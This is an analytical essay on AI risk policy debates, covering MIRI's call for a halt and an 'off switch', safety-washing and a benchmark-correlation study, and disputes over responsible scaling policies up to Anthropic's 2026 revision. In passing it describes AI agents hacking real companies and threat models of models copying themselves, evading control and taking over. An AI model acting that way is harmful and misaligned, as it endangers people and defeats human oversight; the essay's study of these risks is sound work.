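In an interview published on 21 October 2026, Soares put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. He also said he didn't think extinction was inevitable. The decision about his savings is older than the headline suggests, as he said he had not paid into his pension for ten years. His estimate isn't directly comparable with the book's title, because it accounts for both the chance that nobody builds superintelligence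 in the next ten years and the chance of surviving it if someone does.

Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* compares Soares's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone with Geoffrey Hinton's, which is around 10% over the same period. Hubinger's is "more than 10%". The difference affects how much credit each of them should give a careful lab, but even a 10% chance is little reason to oppose a halt.

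### The off switch and the halt

MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which works on how governments could carry out the institute's demands, wants governments to build an "off switch" first and agree on a halt afterwards. Duleba defines the off switch as a set of arrangements that would let governments and labs stop dangerous development quickly if they decided to, including international controls on computing power and working procedures for using them. Governments could build it before they agreed that a halt was necessary, so MIRI presents it as the best objective until there is enough political will for a moratorium.

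The controls would apply to advanced chips. Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and they are hard to make and hide. Soares wants the United States and China to treat these chips like nuclear weapons material, with known locations and international monitoring. He thinks an agreement between the two countries would be enough to keep any company or third country from reaching superintelligence alone.

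MIRI's governance researchers have drafted an international agreement for the halt. It would limit the scale of training, with inspectors checking compliance, and ban research that moves towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. The research ban is the more intrusive part, because governments would have to police research as well as data centers. But limits on chips alone would become less effective over time. If researchers learned to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the chips, a limit that had been safe would now be too high. MIRI's researchers believe their scheme would be sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they warn that progress in AI could weaken it and admit that the political will doesn't exist.

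Soares wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI systems, but he would let work continue on specialised AI, such as systems for cancer research or safer self-driving cars.

MIRI wants the halt to end eventually, and says that never building smarter-than-human AI would be a tragedy. Its update says development should resume only once people's understanding has changed drastically and they can keep the systems away from malicious or careless users. It gives no date or test for either condition, and MIRI admits that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to proceed. Soares has suggested avoiding the problem by giving up on building AGI from scratch and instead making people cleverer or copying human brains into computers. He and Yudkowsky both think people at their present level of ability shouldn't attempt alignment at all, and they hope smarter humans will solve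 it, whereas the labs hope to use smarter machines.

The proposal's open-ended length is a weakness. A government that signed would give up enormous economic and military advantages until scientists reached a level of understanding that nobody can yet describe. MIRI can answer that an end date would be arbitrary, since the danger would not be gone after six months.

### Whether alignment is out of reach

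Many people who fear AI think MIRI gave up too early. One commenter on the January 2024 update thought researchers might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. By their count, only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, and many of those shared the same assumptions. A field that looks stuck may just have the wrong concepts. Late nineteenth-century physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted, until Einstein dropped that assumption.

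The objection is a good reason to fund more unusual research, as the commenter wanted, but a poor reason to keep building AI, because a breakthrough that might take ten years would come too late if the dangerous system arrives in three. A halt would give researchers those ten years. The objection is a criticism of MIRI's choice of work more than of its demand for a halt.

Another participant worried that if alignment seemed to make progress over the next few years, whether or not the progress was real, people might stop listening to MIRI and anyone else who had called it hopeless. Someone on MIRI's side accepted that risk, replying that MIRI should say what it believes and that people should trust it less on other subjects too if it turns out to be wrong. The same person said that without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time, they would be "much less gung-ho about government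 intervention".

Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", and that if he had to choose between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of an average person, he would probably pick Claude's. Although Anthropic perhaps had the most to gain of any lab from good news, he also wrote that he remained very worried about future models.

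### Whether weaker systems give enough warning

The premise about a single try draws the most serious disagreement. In one forum debate, a critic of MIRI allowed that systems might well become riskier and harder to control, but expected people to notice, because failures would become more common long before one could kill everyone, and developers would learn from each. How much they learn depends on how suddenly AI improves. If it improves slowly, developers can study many systems just below the dangerous level, and the lessons should mostly carry over. They might have almost no chance to do this in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors.

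For this reason Asterisk's *More Was Possible* complains that the book never explains why an intelligence explosion is likely and gives the idea two sentences in the introduction. The reviewer also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares cannot change their minds in response to evidence. That seems unfair as a description of their careers, since Yudkowsky reversed his institute's purpose around 2003 and both men gave up on their own research programme. The criticism is fairer when applied to the core of their theory, which took shape before anyone had built a large language model.

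In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, forum users compared the accuracy of forecasts by Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected more gradual progress. One participant concluded that nobody had predicted the path precisely but that Christiano had come closer. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky, in his 2008 paper on AI risk, left the speed of progress open and argued only that people must be able to handle the fastest plausible case.

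MIRI's argument doesn't strictly depend on an intelligence explosion. Gradual progress would also lead to a first system capable of defeating humanity, and nobody will have tested a system in that position before. But the slower the progress, the more that system will resemble earlier ones, and the more relevant a careful lab's experience should be. The book should have argued about speed at greater length.

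It is also unclear whether anyone would act on a warning. Someone in the same forum debate asked for the least worrying event that would lead to a pause, and 2026 has been discouraging on that point. AI agents hacked real companies and the attacks were reported worldwide, but by November the labs had accepted delays of only weeks and no government had ordered a halt. The incidents support the gradualists' view that failures would be visible in advance, but also MIRI's view that little would be done in response.

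Christiano expects gradual progress, but after METR reported in November 2026 on how fast AI research was accelerating, he warned of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", according to Mowshowitz's *AI #194*. Daniel Kokotajlo's main scenario now has the intelligence explosion in 2027. Mowshowitz thinks people have changed their forecasts too much in response, although he agrees that the risk for 2027 is substantial. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

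These shorter forecasts bear on the objection that a halt now would be badly timed. Critics usually argue that a pause would be most valuable late in AI development, when models are good enough to teach researchers something and the public is frightened enough to support it. Amodei's remark that the models of 2023 were too weak to learn from reflects this view. Duleba countered in 2024 that nobody can demonstrate the capabilities that worry MIRI most, and "by the time they can, it will be too late". If Christiano is right about the next year, that late stage has already arrived. The off switch suits both sides better than an immediate halt because governments could build it early and decide later when to use it, but building it would also take time.

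### Whether governments could do it

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, have worked on AI risk since 2016 and wrote an assessment of it for the US government. They don't believe in a treaty. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an October 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Jeremie Harris called one a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it and nobody can yet verify with confidence that China has stopped. He expects a rogue AI to cause a disaster that kills many people, after which he expects Trump to deal directly with Xi. The brothers want the United States to have its enforcement tools ready by then. They also disagree with Yudkowsky about the airstrikes, on which Jeremie Harris said that "certain things don't have to be said."

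The Harrises recommend something close to MIRI's off switch, and their forecast resembles that of Soares, who also says that international agreements tend to come quickly in a crisis. But the Harrises treat a crisis as the likely route to a deal, whereas MIRI wants a deal without one. It is hard to count on a disaster that would frighten two governments and still be survivable.

Both camps can find support in American politics. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an episode of 80,000 Hours' podcast, reports that four in five Americans want safety rules even if those rules slow AI down, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly while 2% think it is too slow. The Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate in November 2026. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the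 House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin sees signs that laws on "kill switches" might attract majorities of that size, though the signs are clearer for some other measures. Such a law would cover part of what MIRI means by an off switch, but only in one country.

MIRI never claimed that a halt was likely. It has argued that the alternatives are worse, which again depends on how hopeless one finds alignment. It now wants the US government to lead in coordinating a global halt, a call it made in an article in The Hill, a newspaper read in Congress, and highlighted in its June 2026 newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch*. Soares has since cited a few encouraging signs, including Xi Jinping's remarks about not losing control of the technology and Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause.

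Yudkowsky sounds less fatalistic than he did in 2022. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and his post on X drew more than 150 million views. Yudkowsky wished a happy "Coxon Day" to all who will one day celebrate it, and the L.A. Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) took him to mean that it isn't too late to change course.

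### Whether a lab should stop alone

MIRI officially wants a halt that binds everyone, which many people who work at labs could support without resigning. But MIRI also believes that a careful lab's attempt to build superintelligence would be nearly as deadly as anyone else's. If so, the lab achieves almost nothing by staying in the race, and Soares asks why companies that are so worried don't "just stop".

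Scott Alexander, the blogger who wanted Amodei to say whether he would join an indefinite pause, thinks this advice, which he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), is bad. By Mowshowitz's account in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander regards a global pause as the best outcome and wants people to work for it. But he thinks it probably won't happen, so a large share of humanity's chances lies in worlds where the race continues. In those worlds, he argues, it helps if the leading companies employ people who take alignment seriously, so a campaign that persuades those people to quit makes things worse. He says SURA makes sense only under some combination of assumptions, including that alignment is close to hopeless without a pause.

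Mowshowitz disagrees. He argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that people who resign from major labs while raising the alarm obviously get results. He adds that the two positions differ less in practice than they appear to, since both men want a global pause.

As Alexander points out, the case for telling careful people to leave the labs depends on how likely their work is to succeed. Anyone who fully accepts MIRI's view of alignment loses little by telling them to leave, since their care would never have been enough. But if they have a fair chance of success, it makes sense to want them to stay while still urging lawmakers to support a halt.

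## Safety-washing and the first dispute over responsible scaling policies

The case for careful people staying at the labs depends on their precautions making a difference. Some connected critics think the precautions mostly win the labs trust. They call this safety-washing, which means presenting work or policies as reducing danger to gain trust, when they reduce it little or not at all. The best-known target is the responsible scaling policy (RSP). Critics were attacking RSPs within weeks of Anthropic publishing the first one in September 2023.

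### From hotel towels to AI labs

The term "safety-washing" is modeled on "greenwashing", which means making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. The standard example is a hotel notice asking guests to reuse their towels to save the planet. Jay Westerveld, who coined "greenwashing", concluded that such businesses often mainly wanted higher profits, according to *Beware safety-washing*, a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

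Scholl (2022) proposed the word "safetywashing" in a LessWrong post of the same name. He expected that as alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would exaggerate how much their projects helped with it. His example was a new company that wanted to train models to use every software interface in the world, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good, though he admitted that he knew only what was on the company's website. He may not have been the first to use the word, since one commenter remembered hearing it a lot in 2018 among people working on AI ethics. They had used it mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack, which might explain why Scholl had found little trace of it.

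According to *Beware safety-washing*, a company might safety-wash by picking whichever approach to safety is most convenient, or by setting up a safety team, showing it to journalists and giving it little power. Either way, people may feel safer than they are, and a company that already gets credit for safety has less reason to work on it.

A commenter on that post argued that safety-washing is harder to judge than greenwashing. An environmentalist can measure a company's emissions, but nobody knows the right approach to AI safety, so critics could use the term to attack anyone whose approach they dislike. The commenter found the arguments about extinction flimsy and thought researchers should work on the harm present systems do. A researcher who does this is sincerely making AI safer, but someone at MIRI might still call the work safety-washing because it does nothing about the extinction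 risk that concerns MIRI.

### A statistical test for safety research

In the discussion of Scholl's post, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety recommended a questionnaire for researchers who claim that a paper reduces existential risk. They would have to explain in writing how it does so, and others could then challenge them. Another reader had filled in similar forms as a psychology student and remembered mostly ticking boxes. That reader expected the questionnaires to increase safety-washing, because researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pushed to say something.

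Two years later, Hendrycks and his colleagues published *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), which used the term more narrowly than Scholl had, to mean presenting improvements in a model's general capabilities as advances in safety. They tried to measure how often the field's own benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, make this possible.

They first gave each model a single score for general capability. They put the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks into a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then found the weighting of the benchmarks, PC₁, along which the models differed most. The capability score of model i is

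Capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
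|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Overseeing AI on tasks people struggle to check | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |

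For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the four benchmarks at the top of the table track general capability at least as closely as ordinary capability tests track each other. A lab could raise its scores on these four by training a larger model and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues thought Google DeepMind had made this mistake with a bias test, part of which its creators had meant only as a comparison. They also criticized research on overseeing superhuman systems, which they said was popular with effective altruists at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They regarded much of this research as capabilities work under another name.

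Models may have become safer even when the correlation is high. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods may well cause fewer accidents, however its developers achieved this. Ren and colleagues object to calling such improvements safety research because they would have happened anyway as models grew. Their test also cannot be applied to a company's policies, because policies have no scores to correlate.

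### Whether safety-washing requires intent

Suppose a lab announces a test that it says will catch dangerous models. If the lab knows that the test misses most of them, it is safety-washing in the plainest sense. If its staff believe in the test and openly say how much it misses, the lab has a weak but honest policy. However good the test is, a lab that promised to run it on every model and skipped one has broken a promise, and a chief executive who demands that rivals run it while his own company does not is a hypocrite.

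A lab is harder to classify if its staff sincerely believe in the test, enjoy the trust it brings and have never carefully checked whether it works. Scholl would probably count this as safety-washing, since he was sure that people who earnestly care put up some of the hotel notices. Ren and colleagues wrote that people can exploit the vagueness of "AI safety" in this way "intentionally or not". One of Scholl's readers described doing it to himself. He had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, and later decided that he had been pursuing what looked like a contribution to AI safety, with only a strained idea of how it would help. Most of the people he met in the field seemed to him to be making the same mistake.

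It seems best to define safety-washing as using a false safety claim to gain trust, whether or not the person knows the claim is false. Without the part about gaining trust, the definition would cover every over-optimistic researcher. If it also required knowledge, critics could almost never prove the charge, and companies would have a reason not to check their own claims.

The best evidence would show what the measure changed. A policy that has delayed a profitable release, or made the company give up something else it wanted, is doing more than winning trust. Internal documents showing that staff doubted a safeguard the company was praising to lawmakers would count against the company, as would dropping the safeguard once nobody was watching. But a policy may have changed nothing because no situation has yet called for it. This was true of RSPs in October 2023, when the first one was about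 a month old and Anthropic's models appeared to be well below the level at which it would require stronger safeguards, so the two sides could argue only about the text.

### The design of 2023

A week after Anthropic published its policy, METR, then called ARC Evals, set out a general policy design for other developers. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who expected gradual progress, with much of the thinking behind the design.

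METR worked out the if-then commitment in more detail. One proposed threshold was a model whose guidance would let most people with a life-sciences degree match specialists with doctorates in developing a biological weapon. To build such a model, a company would need security good enough to prevent theft of the weights. To let anyone use it, including its own staff, the company would also need monitoring and restrictions that reliably prevented work on weapons.

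If tests find the capability before the company can reliably restrict the model's use, the company may not deploy the model. If they find it before the required security is in place, the company must protect the weights as well as it can and develop no more models with such capabilities until its security improves. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check that a company was following its policy, and wanted companies not to change their policies hastily or in secret.

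METR's other example was a model that could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles without human help. For more dangerous capabilities, such as automating AI research in a way that suddenly speeds up progress, METR thought the necessary safeguards might require scientific advances that nobody could schedule. In that case, a policy could commit the developer to pause indefinitely.

Anthropic arranged its policy in levels, loosely modelled on the American government's rules for handling dangerous germs. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a summary for the British government, defines AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) as covering models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but offer little that a search engine doesn't. Claude appeared to be at this level. ASL-3 covers models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or have a limited ability to act on their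 own. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, but its board would have to approve a definition and a way of testing for it before the company scaled past ASL-3.

Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deploying new models whenever it could not meet the safeguards for their safety level. It presented the possibility of a pause as an incentive to solve safety problems, because doing so would allow it to resume scaling. It hoped competition would give other labs the same incentive if they adopted similar policies.

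METR's design also has an exception for a developer that thinks its rivals are racing ahead with unacceptably dangerous scaling. If the developer has tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation, it may in some circumstances continue scaling. It must then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it is using the exception and that its own scaling is no longer safe.

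### What the policies left out

Simeon Campos posted the most detailed attack on this design, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), after studying safety standards in dangerous industries, especially nuclear power, for several months. He argued that RSPs skip the beginning of ordinary risk management. An organisation normally starts by deciding what probability of harm it will accept at each level of severity. It then lists everything that might go wrong and estimates the likelihood and severity of each item. Finally, it reduces the risks until they are below its limits, keeps monitoring them, and tells the people exposed to them.

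American regulators, for instance, require each reactor to be designed so that core damage is expected no more than once in 10,000 years. The RSPs listed capabilities that might lead to a catastrophe but gave no comparable figure for the probability of catastrophe the company would tolerate.

Campos thought this made the policies nearly impossible to check. Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world, but "unlikely" could mean a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand. If it did survive, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had bad luck. He raised the same problem with the threshold for biological weapons, which would be crossed once most people with a life-sciences degree could do specialists' work. Without knowing how much risk the threshold is supposed to allow, nobody can say whether it would be acceptable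 if only a tenth of them could.

Campos also doubted that a short list of capabilities could cover the ways AI might go wrong. The engineers at Chernobyl had not believed that their accident was possible, and at Fukushima everything failed at once. RSPs had no systematic procedure for finding such surprises and, as far as he could see, did not consider how several capabilities might combine.

Campos asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the annual chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, given how poorly developers could then measure capabilities. Some answers were above 1%, and the highest was 5%. Over a decade, an annual risk of 1% adds up to nearly 10%, and one of 5% to about 40%. These were informal guesses from a group he had chosen himself, so they are weak evidence of the actual risk, but they show that informed people thought Anthropic might follow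 its policy fully and still run a risk no other industry would accept.

Nobody has a good way to calculate such a risk, which is a serious difficulty for Campos's proposal. He replied that the nuclear industry also had little data on major accidents in the 1970s, and learned to estimate their likelihood by practising. But engineers can measure the failure rates of a reactor's pumps and valves and combine them, whereas Campos himself stressed that nobody understands how or why AI models work. A panel's estimate for an ASL-3 model would have been mostly judgement. It could still have been useful, because a company that had to publish a figure of 1% would find it harder to call its scaling responsible. Campos also said that "we don't know" is a failure in risk management, and being unable to show that the risk is low is itself a reason for caution.

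Evan Hubinger, who had spent three years at MIRI before joining Anthropic, found the post "very frustrating". In a reply beneath it, he agreed that the current RSPs were insufficient, a significant concession from someone who had helped draft Anthropic's. But he said this wasn't in dispute, and he thought the real question was whether adopting weak policies now would make better laws easier or harder to pass later.

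The charge of safety-washing depends partly on what companies told the public. Anthropic wrote in its summary that its levels would require standards "commensurate with a model's potential for catastrophic risk". Campos pointed out that Anthropic had already specified its ASL-3 safeguards while it was still working out how to measure the biological risks. The charge fits the summary's wording better than the policy itself, which did require the company to do some useful and expensive things.

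Christiano thought Anthropic's policy was a significant step in the right direction. He cited its ASL-3 standard, under which criminals should be unlikely to steal the model weights and hostile governments should be unable to do so without significant expense. He also thought the tests for ASL-3 were more than 90% likely to give a warning before an irreversible catastrophe. He considered a lab with an imperfect RSP considerably safer than one without an RSP, and wanted critics to keep that in mind.

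Campos thought the difference between METR's ideal and the companies' actual policies protected both from criticism, since a defender could always reply that an early version was weak but would improve. He asked for evidence of any industry's standards improving that much within five years. Aviation standards did improve, but over decades and after many crashes. A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* had described how standards declined in the Fair Trade movement, where the involvement of large companies seems to have weakened existing standards and encouraged the spread of undemanding labels.

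### Whether the tests could trigger a pause

Even a company that means to keep its promise will pause only if its tests find the danger. Readers raised this problem at once in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policies*, by ARC Evals (now METR). One predicted that developers would define some measures of safety, train their models until they scored well, scale them up a great deal and then lose control of them. Another said that a commitment to respond to risks would cover only the risks that somebody noticed. Tests could show that a model was dangerous but, without fundamental breakthroughs, not that it was safe.

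Hubinger accepted most of this in his defence. He distinguished tests of whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried from tests of whether it would ever try. He thought developers could make the first kind reliable with careful engineering, including extra training to bring out what a model can do, but nobody knew how to make the second kind reliable. He therefore argued that an RSP should let a company proceed with a model if capability tests showed it was incapable of taking over, and should state openly that the safety test for more powerful models did not exist yet. If researchers never learned to understand models well enough to design that test, the company would stay paused.

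This is why he called RSPs "pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some idea of when it should end, and could ask companies and governments to write that condition into an RSP. People who wanted a permanent stop could ask for conditions that were practically impossible to meet. He thought a call for a "pause" gave officials nothing definite to enact, while a lab could adopt an RSP immediately and a government could then make it binding on everyone. It is also easier to get a company to give up profits from a future model than from the one it is selling now.

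The argument is good if the gap stays open until somebody has a real solution. One reader feared that, with the labs under pressure to produce numbers, people would fill it with whatever they could already measure. The reader had seen neuroscientists spend years studying attention by changing the number of green blocks on a screen and recording reaction times, while privately admitting that they had no idea what attention was. Hubinger replied that any account of how AI could go well has to assume that some unsolved problem will be solved. That is fair, but his account also assumes that a company under commercial pressure will admit when it lacks a solution.

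The exception for a lab whose rivals are racing ahead makes this assumption harder to accept. Campos called it the "white knight clause" and said it "kills commitments", because every lab considers itself one of the good ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would all say they needed to be at the frontier to solve alignment, and Meta would say it was preventing a concentration of power. He didn't expect the duty to inform the authorities to help much, because a government that left a company to save the world would probably not be paying attention. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version of the clause.

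A promise to pause that lapses when competitors don't pause would probably lapse in the situation where people most wanted it to apply. METR could say that without this clause, careful companies might stop while careless ones continued, but every safety-branded lab already gives that as its reason for building AI at all.

### "Responsible" and "a pragmatic middle ground"

The angriest part of the dispute was about how the policies were described. METR had originally called RSPs "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry. On a podcast on 6 October 2023, Amodei presented Anthropic's policy in much the same way, and said of stopping development altogether, "that extreme position doesn't make much sense to me either". Campos also objected to the name "responsible scaling", because a company that uses it is claiming that its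 scaling is safe before running the safety tests. He preferred "voluntary safety commitments", and wrote that if the chance of a catastrophe was 1%, "catastrophic scaling" would be more accurate.

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour accused members of the AI risk community of lying. They wrote that many members privately believed a saner world would already have stopped building AGI, but in public talked mostly about responsible scaling policies (RSPs) because stopping seemed politically impossible. When the two asked for a halt, politicians and others told them that most of the community disagreed. Leahy and Alfour singled out Christiano and said people were using his RSPs "to safety-wash scaling".

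Commenters on the essay thought "lying" was the wrong word. One wrote that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 without deceiving anybody, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. Another asked whether most people at the labs and funders believed in a halt at all. If they didn't, their silence was ordinary disagreement. Leahy and Alfour had a stronger point about the effect, because officials who heard only about RSPs would not learn that many experts regarded a stop as ideal and doubted only that it was achievable. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #35*, Joe Collman wanted everyone with influence over policy to know this.

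The essay challenged anyone who believed in a stop to say so in writing, and at least two defenders of RSPs did. Christiano wrote that in an ideal world the safest course would be to pause immediately, and that a sufficiently competent state would already be regulating. He did not think voluntary policies could substitute for regulation, because not every company would adopt them and nobody would supervise them adequately. He estimated that very good RSPs might cut the risk by a factor of ten, which could still leave a 1% chance of extinction. He agreed that people could reasonably refuse to call that "responsible" and that the name might be wrong. He supported RSPs because he expected them to make regulation more likely, and said he would have had significant reservations otherwise.

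In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, put the risk of misaligned AI running the world at between 10% and 90% if developers soon built AI powerful enough to do so with current methods. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development, perhaps for decades, and stop making the most useful AI chips. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president.

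Karnofsky nevertheless promoted RSPs because few people shared his estimate. Some thought the danger far-fetched, some thought researchers would solve the problems in time, and others worried more about falling behind rival countries. He thought all these groups could agree to stop if a specific danger appeared, and that once they accepted that a pause might be necessary, they could argue about stricter conditions. He was less sure about campaigning for an immediate pause, because the resulting pause might have loopholes or cover only some countries. Companies could continue to improve their chips and methods during such a pause, and might advance extremely fast when it ended.

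Karnofsky called responsible scaling policies (RSPs) a "robustly good compromise", which annoyed a reader who objected to compromising at all. The reader wrote that you don't negotiate with someone who wants to kill you over how many limbs they may take. Karnofsky could answer that refusing to negotiate makes sense only for someone with the power to refuse, and that the labs were going to continue whether or not the critics accepted RSPs.

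Another reply was that Karnofsky had underestimated the public. Control AI, a group formed that October to campaign against the labs' proposals, commissioned a YouGov poll in Britain. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported that 60% supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans and 74% thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human abilities. The poll's sponsor was campaigning on the issue, and people can support a ban without having considered its drawbacks, but the results still suggest that companies and governments were harder to persuade than voters.

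### The campaign at Bletchley Park

The dispute mattered outside the forums because the British government was about to hold the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in early November 2023, and "responsible capability scaling" was on the agenda. Stacey and Milmo's *AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster', expert fears* reported Leahy's fear that governments would agree on rules that let companies continue to develop "god-like" AI almost unchecked.

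Control AI campaigned in London before the summit with a truck that read "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". It also made a video about Christiano that one LessWrong user considered a personal attack. Because Leahy and Alfour shared Control AI's posts and had similar messages, the same user inferred that they were connected to or in contact with the group, and asked them to say so openly.

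The slogan was unfair to Anthropic's policy, which did contain checks and at least a conditional limit. Control AI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* also says that all the major labs admitted to a 10–25% chance of AGI wiping out humanity. Listeners took a similar range from a podcast with Amodei, who was speaking for himself. The campaigners had a better argument for treating scaling as the problem. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction risk, pointed out that most practical AI research, such as work on detecting cancer, isn't concerned with scaling. A government could therefore restrict scaling and keep most of AI's expected benefits.

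Control AI claims to have succeeded, saying that the summit's communiqué did not endorse scaling and that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, refused to use the term when asked to. It is hard to know how much of this was the group's doing. The labs also got much of what they wanted, since the largest ones, even Meta, published safety policies for the summit. In *On the UK Summit*, Mowshowitz called this an "excellent development" because people could now compare the policies and press for better ones.

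The critics had a clearer effect on METR. On 26 October, a day after Campos published his post, METR revised its proposal in response to readers. It replaced "a pragmatic middle ground" with "broad appeal". It had called RSPs one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and now added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It had also said that adopting an RSP should be a reliable sign that a company "will in fact" recognise when to stop, and now presented this as an ideal. The changes answer part of the charge of safety-washing, because an organisation that only wanted to win trust would have had little reason to weaken its claims. But the original version had already been available for a month to officials preparing for the summit.

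### Which predictions anyone could check

Nobody can test the factor of ten that Christiano claimed that autumn, because nobody can observe what the risk would have been without RSPs. The guesses Campos collected are almost as hard to test. If the annual chance of extinction were 5%, humanity would still have an 86% chance of surviving three years, so its survival would be only weak evidence against that figure.

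METR predicted that within a few months, more than one developer would adopt "a reasonably strong initial RSP". There were several policies by the time of the summit, but it is hard to agree on which were reasonably strong. A later LessWrong review of ARC Evals' proposal concluded that nobody knew how to write an RSP that would predictably avoid being either far too strict or very weak.

The disagreement about improvement is easier to settle. METR expected outsiders to compare the policies and companies to strengthen them as they gained experience, while Campos expected the labs to push for weak versions. Anyone can compare successive versions to see whether the thresholds became more precise, whether outsiders gained any power to enforce them and whether the company still promised to pause. Campos had asked to see improvement over five years, a period ending in 2028.

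Hubinger and Christiano predicted that voluntary policies would help governments pass binding ones. If lawmakers copied the RSPs and then made them stricter, that would support the prediction, although lawmakers might have acted sooner if the RSPs had not existed. Laws that merely required companies to follow policies they had written themselves would look more like what Campos feared. Hubinger also expected governments to get many chances in quick succession to revise their rules as AI became more important to the economy, but Campos doubted that there would be time.

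The most informative test of a responsible scaling policy would come when a lab built a model that required safeguards the lab didn't have. The lab might then pause, invoke an exception or rewrite the policy first. Critics say Anthropic rewrote its policy in this way with version 3.0 in February 2026.

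## Whether Anthropic broke its promise to pause

Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its responsible scaling policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions required the company to stop training or hold back a model whenever its safeguards fell behind. Under the new version, it promises to do so only in certain situations, which depend on what its rivals are doing. Many critics within the AI risk community called this a broken promise. The company's defenders answered that it had always been free to revise the policy. That is true, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic had also written down what sort of revisions to expect.

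### What Anthropic wrote in 2023

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) said it would test a model every three months and each time the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better methods, had grown fourfold. It set the tests to trigger somewhat below the dangerous level. If a test triggered before the next level's safeguards were ready, the company would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already reached the next level, staff would lock down its weights and senior executives would consider deleting them.

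Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. In its summary for the British government, Anthropic wrote that it was "unilaterally adopting" these rules and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the most notable of them.

The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a level or adjusting a test. It could imagine loosening the rules substantially in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. In a footnote about how to measure risk, Anthropic said that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one.

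Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

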